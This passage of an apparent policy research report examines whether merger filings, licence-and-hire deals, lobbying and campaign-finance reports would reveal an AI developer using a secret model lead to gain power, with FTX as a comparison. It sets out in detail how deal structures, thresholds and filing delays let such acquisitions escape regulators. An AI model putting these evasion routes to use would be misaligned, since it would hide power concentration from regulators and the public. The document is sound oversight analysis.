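Whether a buyer must report a deal depends mainly on the value of the shares or assets it will hold afterward. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year in line with gross national product. *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (FTC, 2026) sets the current ones, which have applied since February 17.

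| What the buyer will hold | Is a filing due, if no exemption applies? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the two sides |

The middle band leaves a gap for AI start-ups, which can be very valuable before they own or sell much. A developer could pay $500 million for an independent company with thirty researchers, $20 million in the bank and no customers, and not have to file. It could also buy five unrelated start-ups for $130 million each without filing, because the agencies don't add together purchases from different sellers.

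When a filing is due, the process described by the FTC goes as follows:

1. The two sides sign a contract or letter of intent, and each files a form with both agencies. The buyer pays a fee of between $35,000 and $2.46 million.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, while one of the agencies carries out a first review.
3. The agency either lets the waiting period end or sends a "second request", which demands internal documents and data and stops the companies from closing.
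4. Once both companies have substantially complied, the agency usually has another 30 days.
5. It can then drop the matter, negotiate changes to the deal or ask a court to block it.

Only roughly 2% or 3% of reported deals in recent years received second requests, but a second request can delay a deal for months. The Justice Department cleared Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company, more than seven months after the companies announced it. If a developer's lead lasts only two or three months, a wait like that could outlast it, so the developer would have a good reason to avoid filing even if it had nothing to hide.

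The agencies keep the filings secret. According to the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), they don't normally reveal even that a company has filed, except in legal proceedings. The main exception is that they publish a list of deals whose waiting periods they ended early. In December 2025 the list showed they had cleared Nvidia to buy $5 billion of Intel shares, about 4% of the company, though Nvidia had announced the plan three months before. A few other officials now get copies of filings. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* reports that Washington and Colorado require companies to send them to the state attorney general, that California will do so from 2027, and that the Pentagon has required copies of some filings since February 2026.

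A developer's filing would also be one of many. Companies reported 2,555 deals in the year to September 2026, or about ten per working day, according to the preliminary total in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026).

### The form now in use

Companies filed much the same form from 1978 until February 2025, when the FTC introduced a longer one. The new form required them to describe in their own words where their products competed, including products they planned to sell, and how they supplied each other or each other's rivals. It also required them to submit more internal documents.

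The longer form lasted about a year before a federal judge in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026 (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form*). The judge called its benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated", according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*. The FTC investigates only about 8% of reported deals, so the companies in the other 92% would have paid for the extra work with little or no benefit. A&O Shearman adds that the FTC couldn't name one illegal merger in the old form's history that the new form would have stopped. That is a demanding test, since an agency can't easily list the mergers it failed to notice.

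An appeals court refused to keep the longer form in force while the FTC appealed, so the old form returned on March 19 (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*). Companies may still use the longer form. The appeal is now on hold, and the agencies told the court in May that they aimed to propose new requirements by the end of 2026 (Mondaq, *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation Leaving Current Form in Place*). A&O Shearman doesn't expect a final replacement before 2028.

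On the old form, companies identify themselves and their owners, describe the deal, attach financial statements and report their US revenue by industry code. They also submit studies that their officers or directors used to judge the deal's effect on competition and sales. The form is therefore most useful for identifying deals between companies that already sell similar things.

### What needs no filing

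Size isn't the only limit. The law covers purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in partnerships, and it exempts some of those.

| What the developer does | Why it usually needs no filing |
|---|---|
| Buys non-voting shares, or debt that can later convert into shares | Only voting shares count, though the conversion may need a filing |
| Takes a minority interest in a partnership or limited liability company | A filing is due only if the buyer gains control, which generally means a right to half the profits or half the assets if the business closes |
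| Buys up to 10% of a company's voting shares purely as an investment | Exempt at any price, as long as the buyer doesn't intend to influence the company's basic business decisions |
| Moves a business between two companies that the same person controls | The law treats both companies as part of one "person" |
| Buys a foreign start-up | Exempt if the start-up's US sales and its US assets are each $133.9 million or less |
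| Orders chips or other new equipment | Exempt as an ordinary purchase of goods |
| Takes a non-exclusive licence and hires people | Usually not treated as an acquisition |
| Builds a competing business itself | It acquires nothing |

The investment exemption would cover many purchases made on a model's advice. A developer could put $5 billion into a company worth $125 billion, as in the earlier trading example, without notifying the antitrust agencies, provided it stayed passive. If it bought more than 5% of a listed company, it would still have to file a public Schedule 13D or 13G. The agencies generally don't accept that a competitor is a passive investor, but whether a developer competes with a company may depend on a product the developer hasn't announced.

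Convertible debt lets a buyer invest first and notify the antitrust agencies later. Amazon used convertible notes when it began investing in Anthropic in 2023. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies complain that by the time some investors convert such securities and file, the deal has already removed a competitor from the market.

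The exemption for companies under common control could hide a transfer of the lead itself. If a developer's founder also controlled a private trading firm, the founder could move the unreleased model and the team behind it into that firm without notifying the antitrust agencies. Minority shareholders in the developer might object if they learned of the transfer.

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. In 2012 Bazaarvoice, which ran product reviews for online shops, bought its main rival, PowerReviews, for about $168 million and didn't have to report the deal. The Justice Department found out anyway and sued. In January 2014, about a year and a half after the companies combined, a judge ruled the merger unlawful, relying heavily on internal documents about eliminating the competitor.

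### Growth from within

A developer with a large enough lead might not need to buy companies. Suppose it wants to enter financial research. It could pay $1 billion for a firm with a thousand analysts, but it would have to notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. Or it could spend $50 million building a similar service on its internal model, undercut the firm and take its customers. The second plan would give it much the same market position without any notice to the agencies.

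The choice also depends on how good the model is. The more of a company's work the model can do, the less reason the developer has to buy that company. A strong lead could therefore produce fewer merger filings than a weak one, so counting a developer's acquisitions could be a misleading way to measure how much power it is gaining.

Antitrust law offers limited help even after the event. It forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) the Supreme Court distinguished this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A developer that beat an entire industry because its AI was better would have a good defence.

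Its customers and ruined competitors would notice its success, but they might attribute it to a public model, low prices or heavy spending, and nobody would have to file anything disclosing the real reason. A developer would still have to buy or rent things a model can't easily produce, such as a power station with a grid connection, a chip factory, a bank's licence or decades of medical records. Merger filings are most likely to catch purchases of this kind, and energy and banking regulators often have to approve them too.

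### Licence-and-hire deals and large stakes

Since 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly made deals to license AI start-ups' technology and hire their staff. The start-up can use the licence fee to pay its investors, leaving them in much the same position as a sale would. It then continues operating, sometimes with few of the people who made it valuable.

| Deal | Reported price | Form | Notified in the US? | What regulators did |
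|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Non-exclusive licence; hired two founders and most of the staff | Reportedly not | FTC inquiry with no public result; UK review and clearance; EU review dropped |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence; hired both founders and some researchers | Not known to have been | Reported Justice Department inquiry with no public result |
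| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% non-voting stake; hired the chief executive | Not known to have been | No known action |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; hired the chief executive and some researchers | Not known to have been | No known action |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | Non-exclusive licence; hired the founder and other executives | Apparently not | Justice Department investigation, still open in September 2026 |

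The fourth column is uncertain because filings are secret, and outsiders mostly have to infer from a deal's structure and speed whether the companies filed. Google announced the Windsurf deal on the same day that OpenAI's plan to buy the company for about $3 billion fell through. Google couldn't have bought Windsurf outright that quickly, because it would have had to file and then wait.

Whether a buyer must notify the antitrust agencies can depend on whether the shares carry votes. Nvidia had to notify the agencies before paying $5 billion for about 4% of Intel because those shares carried votes. Meta paid almost three times as much for nearly half of Scale AI, which supplied training data to several of Meta's rivals, but apparently didn't have to notify the agencies because its shares were non-voting. Some of those rivals soon cut back their work with Scale AI, so the deal affected competition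 even though Meta gained no votes.

The agencies have gone furthest in pursuing Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department opened an investigation shortly after the deal was announced in December and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The department is asking whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. It could fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't undo the deal.

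The price suggests that Nvidia wanted more than an ordinary licence. Investors had valued the whole of Groq at $7 billion, according to 许's Chinese report on the inquiry, *规避反垄断审查？*. Nvidia paid 2.4 times that for technology that Groq may also license to others. But Groq still operates and sells cloud computing, and people familiar with the investigation told the *Times* that it might find nothing wrong. Nvidia has publicly defended the arrangement as a success for American innovation.

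The investigation doesn't seem to have deterred Nvidia. According to an August 2026 headline that 许 links to, Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license models from Poolside, an AI developer, invest $1 billion in the company and hire more than a hundred of its staff.

### Whether the law already covers them

Several officials think licence-and-hire deals are already acquisitions. *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a senior FTC official argued that these deals clearly transfer assets covered by antitrust law. That argument concerns whether the agencies can challenge the deals, not the narrower question of whether companies must report them beforehand. *Mergers and Acquisitions*, a legal manual, notes that an exclusive licence may count as an acquisition under the notification rules, and the FTC has a special rule for drug patents.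 But the AI deals use non-exclusive licences, and American law doesn't treat employees as assets that one company can sell to another.

The agencies also have an anti-evasion rule, Rule 801.90, which lets them disregard a deal's structure and look at its substance if the companies chose that structure to avoid filing. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in a March 19 letter to Nvidia's chief executive that the Groq deal might have broken this rule. A&O Shearman points out that the agencies have rarely used it. They would need to show that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid filing, and Nvidia could say that it wanted only Groq's engineers and chip designs.

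The penalty for failing to file would do little to deter a company this size. In January 2026 the maximum was $53,088 a day, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*. A year-long violation would cost about $19.4 million, or 0.1% of what Nvidia paid for the Groq deal.

The FTC and the Justice Department are considering a change to the rules. In March they requested comment on whether the rules should cover licence-and-hire deals and certain non-exclusive licences, saying they had seen "an uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor. Such a rule would be hard to write without covering ordinary business, because companies often license software and hire each other's engineers, and few would want to wait 30 days to do so. A rule might work better if it applied only when a company paid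 more than a set amount for a licence and hired, say, a third of the other company's technical staff within a year. But buyers could then stay just under the limits.

These deals avoid merger filings much better than they avoid publicity. All five deals in the table became public within days, because well-known founders changed jobs and the companies announced it. But without a filing, the agencies lost the chance to see internal documents and stop the deals beforehand. A similar deal for a little-known start-up with six good researchers might get no press coverage.

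### How buyers respond to the thresholds

*Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that Congress exempted small deals from notification because it assumed they rarely harm competition and reviewing them would waste time. Research on the thresholds suggests that this assumption is too optimistic, because companies change what they buy, and how they buy it, when they know a deal won't be reviewed.

The best evidence comes from 2001, when Congress raised the main reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million, exempting a large share of American mergers at once. Reported deals fell from 4,926 in the year to September 2000 to 1,187 two years later, though the end of the dot-com boom explains part of the fall. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. An economic slump should affect both groups, so a difference that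 emerged after 2001 was probably due to the new threshold. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, while newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. The change gave companies that didn't compete little extra reason to merge, since the agencies would rarely have objected to their mergers anyway.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) accepts that companies responded to the change, but objects that the study doesn't show the extra mergers did any harm. Two companies in the same industry may serve different towns, or may become more efficient together. Wollmann later addressed this in *How to Get Away with Merger* by studying American dialysis clinics, which large chains often buy a few at a time. The FTC usually stepped in when a reportable purchase would have left patients with little choice,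 but similar purchases went through when they were exempt from reporting. His explanation is that "governments can’t block what they don’t see". After the exempt purchases, patients had more hospital stays and lower survival.

Deals priced close to the notification threshold provide a second kind of evidence. If companies ignored the threshold, the number of deals should change smoothly as the price rises past it. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals just below it than a smooth pattern would predict. Many of these deals had terms that gave the parties room to set a lower price, such as payments that depended on later results. Afterwards the buyers and their competitors had higher profit margins, which is consistent with weaker competition. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) concludes that companies can manipulate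 deals to escape scrutiny. The study can't show that any particular buyer did so, since some deals would have been priced just below the threshold anyway.

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list their unreported acquisitions from 2010 to 2019, and it published its findings in September 2021. The main analysis covered 616 acquisitions worth at least $1 million each. Ninety-four of them were above the main size threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons, such as the size of the seller or an exemption. Another nine would have passed the threshold if it had counted deferred or conditional payments to founders and key staff. Most of the 616 were small, and the study didn't measure whether they harmed competition. But it shows that five closely watched companies could each buy about one business a month without a premerger filing.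 The agencies got the full list only because the FTC used a special power to demand it, about ten years after the earliest deals.

An AI developer would have even more ways to avoid notification than the companies in Kepler's study. Those companies mainly changed the price, which works only for deals near the reporting threshold. An AI developer could also change the form of the deal, as Nvidia and Meta did, which works at almost any price.

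### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general duty to notify mergers, but its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate deals on its own initiative, including for four months after a completed deal becomes public. It can review a deal if the target's UK turnover is above £100 million, or if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK, subject to some minimum sizes. Since January 2025 it has also been able to review a deal if one company alone has a third of a market and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to Britain. This last test could cover the purchase of a start-up with no revenue, but only if the buyer is already large in the UK.

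The CMA also takes a broader view of what counts as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence and the team's know-how, gave it the power to review the deal. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor in Britain. This is probably the clearest ruling anywhere that a licence and the hiring of a team can amount to a merger.

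The CMA has been less successful with large stakes. It spent fifteen months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that it couldn't review the partnership, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI but hadn't taken control. It also found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside its thresholds, mainly because Anthropic's business in Britain was then too small. A start-up can be very important to the future of AI long before it sells much in any one country.

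The European Commission's main tests for merger notification depend on revenue. The best-known test is met when the companies' combined worldwide revenue exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU revenue. A takeover of a young AI company will often not meet the second condition because the target earns too little in the EU.

The Commission tried to close this gap in 2021. Article 22 of the EU's merger law lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission, which began to encourage referrals even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. It used this approach against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines that was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests, for about $8 billion. Grail had no revenue in Europe. The Commission blocked the deal in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without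 permission. The fine lapsed after the EU's highest court ruled on September 3, 2024 that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, since a country can't refer a deal that falls outside its own merger law.

The judgment led seven countries to withdraw, within weeks, their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The Commission already considered the deal a merger, but it had to drop the case. Germany's competition authority later agreed that the deal was a merger but found that it couldn't act either, because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

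Several EU countries can still call in smaller deals, and the Commission can accept referrals from them. Italy used its power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2024, though Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Germany and Austria also require notification of deals worth more than €400 million and €200 million respectively, if the target has significant operations in the country. A 2023 judgment about the French broadcasting company Towercast confirmed that national authorities can also challenge a completed deal as an abuse of a dominant position.

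The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies designated as "gatekeepers" to tell the Commission about every planned merger involving digital services, however small, and the Commission publishes a list each year. The first gatekeepers included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. Britain similarly requires a few designated companies to report certain share purchases worth at least £25 million. These rules give regulators a fuller list of acquisitions than the American system does, but they too depend on what counts as a merger, so a company that only licenses another's technology and hires its staff could still argue that it has nothing to report.

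### What a reviewer would learn from a filing

Suppose a developer buys a large company that processes insurance claims, because its unreleased model can do most of the staff's work. The price is $3 billion, no exemption applies, and both companies file. The form identifies overlaps using codes for the industries in which each company earns revenue. The developer earns no revenue from insurance claims or from its internal model, so the codes don't overlap and the deal looks harmless. Under the longer form that the court struck down, the developer would have had to disclose planned products that might compete with the target's. That could have revealed a plan to sell a claims service, though perhaps not a model meant only for internal use.

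The internal documents are a better source. The old form still requires studies that officers or directors used to assess competition, markets and possible sales growth, as well as papers on the savings they expected from the deal. A board paper might forecast that AI would cut the cost of handling a claim by 80%. If the best public models could cut it by only 30%, the reviewer would have a strong hint that the developer had a better, unreleased model. But the reviewer would have to know what public models could do in a specialised job, and would normally have 30 days to review the deal. The paper could also mention "savings from automation" without explaining how the developer would achieve them.

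An AI system might also have written the analysis. On the form, filers give the name and title of the individuals who prepared each document, and it isn't clear what a developer should enter if no individual did. The agencies have asked for comments on whether companies should disclose their use of AI in preparing a filing. Such a disclosure could show that a model had sorted the documents, but not necessarily that one had chosen the target.

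Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* notes that the agencies can still seek the information the longer form required, through voluntary requests or a second request. They would be much more likely to do this if the developer were buying a rival AI laboratory. The main question then would be how the two companies' future models might compete, and staff would almost certainly ask what each had in development. A developer could avoid being asked this by licensing the rival's technology and hiring its researchers instead of buying the company.

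The agencies also rely on companies to hand over the right documents. In January 2025 the Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering or leaving out documents, or failing to file at all, in at least sixteen deals in 2021 and 2022. KKR denied wrongdoing. Robinson reports that a proposed $250 million penalty is now before the court. A penalty that large for filing violations may make other companies more careful. But the accusations came more than two years after the deals, and a developer's secret model would be long out of date by then.

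Even a reviewer who read about the model in a board paper would decide only whether the deal was likely to reduce competition. A developer new to insurance claims processing might increase competition in that market. The agency would then have little reason to object, the waiting period would expire, and the board paper would stay confidential.

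## Whether anyone would connect the records in time

A merger reviewer, a market regulator and an election official could each hold evidence about the same developer without knowing that the others did. Someone would have to combine that evidence before the developer's gains became hard to reverse. The public could start combining it about three and a half months after the developer acted, but a full set of records could take seven months or more, and no agency is responsible for assembling one.

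### Four acts on one calendar

Suppose that on January 2, in a year without federal elections, a private American developer starts buying a 4% stake, worth $5 billion, in a listed company. The same day, it begins lobbying on a new subject, its founder gives $5 million to a super PAC, and it signs a licence-and-hire deal. The dates below ignore weekends and holidays.

| Act on January 2 | What regulators could see first | When the public could see it | Days until then |
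|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchases | Orders without a name on the next trading day, then a large-trader form around January 12 | May 15, on Form 13F, if the developer already files one | 133 |
| Lobbying | The same report as the public | April 20, in the quarterly report | 108 |
| Gift to the super PAC | The same report as the public | July 31, or February 20 if the super PAC reports monthly | 210 or 49 |
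| Licence-and-hire deal | Usually nothing | Whenever the companies or the press reveal it | Unknown |

The lobbying report, the 13F and the super PAC's half-yearly report would all be public by July 31. In an election year the super PAC would have to name the founder by April 15, so the 13F would come last, on May 15. A first-time filer's 13F wouldn't be due until February 14 of the following year, 408 days after the developer began buying. If the founder had given the money to a political nonprofit instead, the public might never learn of the gift.

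If Anthropic's lead is typical, the model in use on January 2 would be on sale before the lobbying report appeared, and the developer would have a newer one by then. The developer could sell its shares if someone objected, but the start-up's researchers would have worked for it for months and would be hard to send back.

### What METR's doubling time adds

AI can improve a great deal during these delays. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that pace, horizons would be about twice as long when the lobbying report came out on day 108, 2.3 times as long by the 13F deadline on day 133, 3.8 times by day 210 and 13 times by day 408.

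So a quarterly deadline that suits a slower industry lets AI models' time horizons roughly double before the public learns anything. This doesn't mean the developer becomes twice as powerful or doubles its lead. If every developer improves at the same speed, one that is 90 days ahead stays 90 days ahead, and its internal model's time horizon stays about 1.8 times as long as the best public model's (2^(90/110)). The 110-day doubling time is estimated from public models, and an internal model could be improving faster.

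A further limit is that the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most jobs are messier and involve other people, which is certainly true of lobbying and deal-making. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection using data on real work inside two developers. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If Naam is right, a 108-day delay covers much less than one doubling of the time horizon for the kind of work that matters here.

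Statisticians also disagree about how to read the scale. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time looks fairly robust. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Changing the tasks has a larger effect. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger task set cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The close match between 110 days and the lobbying deadline is therefore partly luck, but the delays and the doubling times are clearly of similar length.

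### Why the records stay apart

The four acts would leave records with the SEC, the FEC, two offices in Congress and possibly the antitrust agencies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the main financial regulators, and a Treasury research office that supports it can demand data from financial companies. But the council looks for threats to the financial system, and neither the FEC nor the FTC is a member.

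Confidentiality rules prevent officials from sharing some of these records even when they want to. In 1985, two federal appeals courts ruled that the FTC couldn't give merger filings to state attorneys general, which helps explain why some states now demand their own copies. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data more freely to find waste and fraud, but an executive order can't override confidentiality laws passed by Congress.

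A congressional committee faces fewer obstacles than an agency. It can ask for merger filings, subpoena a broker's records and question the developer's executives under oath. But it would need a reason to investigate, and the developer might be lobbying its members or funding their campaigns.

Public records are harder to connect because each system identifies companies differently. The SEC gives every filer its own number, and the lobbying register uses another. Campaign reports list individual donors by name, address and employer. Swap reports use an international 20-character code called the legal entity identifier. Congress told financial regulators in 2022 to adopt common data standards, and in 2024 nine agencies proposed using that code, but the FEC and the lobbying offices were not among them. A computer could still match most records by name. Name matching would fail if the developer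 bought shares through a subsidiary with an unrelated name, or the founder used a personal company.

### The ownership register after 2025

Congress tried to make such companies easier to trace with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The act required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which people ultimately owned or controlled them. Reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted American companies and American owners.

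That exemption is now permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on August 11, and it took effect three days later. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans had already supplied. Some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but a foreign investment fund doesn't have to report an American who controls it. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that domestic companies might have to report again. The act remains law, so a later administration could write a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted data again.

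For a developer, the loss is limited because the public could never search the register and the act already exempted large operating companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. The register would have been most useful against a small shell company that a founder owned personally, because investigators could have looked up the founder's name without first getting help from a bank or a court.

### What the filings recorded about FTX

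The closest real test is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that secretly spent FTX customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried's group traded, invested, lobbied and made disguised political donations at the same time. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) reviews the later investigations for the bankruptcy court. Together, the report and the criminal case show fairly well what each set of rules caught.

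| Regime | What it recorded | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Little, because FTX was private | Alameda's use of customers' money |
| Market surveillance | Little of the trading in crypto tokens | The same |
| Reports of large holdings | Bankman-Fried's stake in Robinhood | Who had really paid for it |
| Lobbying register | FTX's lobbyists and their interest in crypto policy | The campaign money behind the same effort |
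| Campaign-finance reports | Large gifts from three executives | That Alameda had funded many of them |
| Premerger notification | Unknown, because filings are secret | Probably most of the group's investments |

The Robinhood stake shows how an investor can file a report without revealing the important fact. In May 2022 Bankman-Fried disclosed that he had bought more than 7% of the online broker, a stake worth about $648 million according to The Block's *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore 'red flags'*. He held the shares through Emergent Fidelity Technologies, an Antigua company. Prosecutors later said he had bought them with FTX customers' money, and Cleary reports that they found no public connection between Emergent and the FTX companies. Bankman-Fried had taken some care to comply, since a law firm had advised him on both the public filing and the merger-notification rules.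 The later ownership register wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it covered foreign companies only if they had registered to do business in the United States.

Campaign-finance reports were more misleading. Bankman-Fried reported $39.9 million of contributions in 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023). Investigators eventually identified more than 1,000 contributions, worth over $200 million, by the group and people connected with it. The gifts under his own name were about a fifth of that total.

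Two other executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, served as straw donors, giving someone else's money in their own names. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information* against Salame, Alameda wired money to the executives' personal accounts, they quickly passed it to campaigns, and Alameda recorded the payments as loans or expenses. Most of these loans had no written agreement, and nobody paid interest on them. Together, the executives and Bankman-Fried made more than 300 unlawful contributions, and campaigns then reported false information to the FEC.

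Singh gave $1.1 million to an LGBTQ political group in July 2022, and Fortune (2023) found the gift in the FEC's data after the indictment. Nothing in the data showed that the money might have come from Alameda. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried also liked to keep his support for Republicans "dark" by using nonprofits that don't name their donors (Press Herald). Salame pleaded guilty. Prosecutors never tried Bankman-Fried on the campaign-finance charge, because the Bahamas said it hadn't extradited him for it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

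The group's investments were so scattered that merger rules would have caught few of them. Between May 2020 and October 2022 it put nearly $6 billion into more than 500 people and ventures, or about 17 a month. Some came from companies tied to Alameda and some from companies tied to FTX. Cleary describes personal loans to founders, purchases of crypto tokens and stakes in companies, often after very little research. One of the larger investments was $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares, which need no merger filing.

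### What exposed the group

Insiders raised concerns long before FTX's collapse. Cleary describes settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. One had worked at FTX's American exchange for less than two months, on a salary of $200,000, and received $1.8 million. FTX then agreed to pay that person's lawyers more than $200,000 a month for five years, and they produced only one three-page memo before the bankruptcy. Another whistleblower alleged that the group was mixing customers' money with its own, which was central to the fraud, and FTX's lawyers tried to settle the claim without investigating it.

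American rules forbid companies to stop their staff from going to the SEC, but staff who receive a large settlement have less reason to go. Outside advisers aren't always a safeguard either. ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* reports that the FTX examiner found one law firm was "directly involved" in management's efforts to hide the link between FTX and Alameda from regulators and investors. This counts against the view that counterparties will reveal what a company wants to hide.

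FTX's collapse began with a leaked document, not with any of the filings in the table. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. A large part of the firm's wealth was FTT, a token that FTX had created itself. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Binance owned so much partly because FTX had used nearly $555 million of the token to help buy out Binance's stake in FTX in 2021. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy on November 11, nine days after the CoinDesk story.

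Before then, anyone could see that Bankman-Fried was becoming powerful. He gave interviews about his donations, testified to Congress and put his name on the Robinhood filing, but the public didn't know how he was paying for it. People might similarly notice an AI developer's lobbying, donations and acquisitions, and attribute them to the ordinary ambition of a rich company.

The comparison with FTX is limited because FTX hid a fraud, not a capability. The fraud depended on customers leaving their money with the company, and one leak was enough to make them ask for it back. A leak would not threaten a developer with a real lead in the same way. If someone leaked test results for its internal model, investors might well value the company more highly.

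FTX was also unusually hard for American regulators to watch, because it ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and dealt mostly in tokens. A developer that bought listed American shares would leave better data, and it could act legally, without using straw donors or lying to banks. So its filings would probably be more accurate than FTX's, but they still wouldn't have to mention the model.

### Journalists, rivals and AI tools

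FTX's collapse also supports a more hopeful view, since a news site and a rival exposed in days what regulators had missed for years. People other than regulators often expose fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light and the media 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Rewards seem to help. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. But the study covers only frauds that someone eventually found, and the same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds go undetected.

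Outsiders can be right for years without persuading regulators. Journalists at the *Financial Times* and several short sellers questioned the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, long before the company admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. In 2019 the German regulator responded by temporarily banning new short sales of Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

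Short sellers make money by exposing weakness, so they would have no use for a developer's secret AI lead. An investor who discovered the lead could profit by buying the developer's shares or copying its trades, and would do best by telling nobody. Rival developers have a stronger motive to speak. They know what public models can do, they hire one another's staff, and they would lose most if the developer pulled ahead. But a rival that also had an unreleased lead might not want officials to start asking about such leads.

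Journalists and campaign groups already join public records about AI companies, as the analyses of the 2026 super PACs show. If six leading developers each filed four lobbying reports and four 13Fs a year, and each had a founder giving to a super PAC that reported twice a year, there would be only about sixty documents a year, which one analyst could read. Finding the shell companies would be harder, and the analyst would not be able to see swaps or merger filings.

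AI tools could help match the records. In 1993, FinCEN began using an AI system to link reports of large cash transactions that seemed to involve the same people or accounts. It processed about 200,000 transactions a week, and in two years it contributed to more than 400 reports for investigators, covering about $1 billion of suspected laundering. Current models could also read contracts and lobbying descriptions and work out which subsidiaries belong to which parent, but an agency would still need the legal right to read another's confidential files.

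Even perfectly matched records might be weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer is using a large secret lead to gain power, and that each of the four acts on January 2 is twice as likely if it is. If the acts were independent, all four together would be 16 times as likely, and the analyst's estimate should rise to about 14%. But a rich company that is simply expanding tends to invest, lobby, donate and license technology at the same time. If the four acts together are only three times as likely with a secret lead as without one, the estimate rises to about 3%. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the developers has good data to replace them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies use AI internally.

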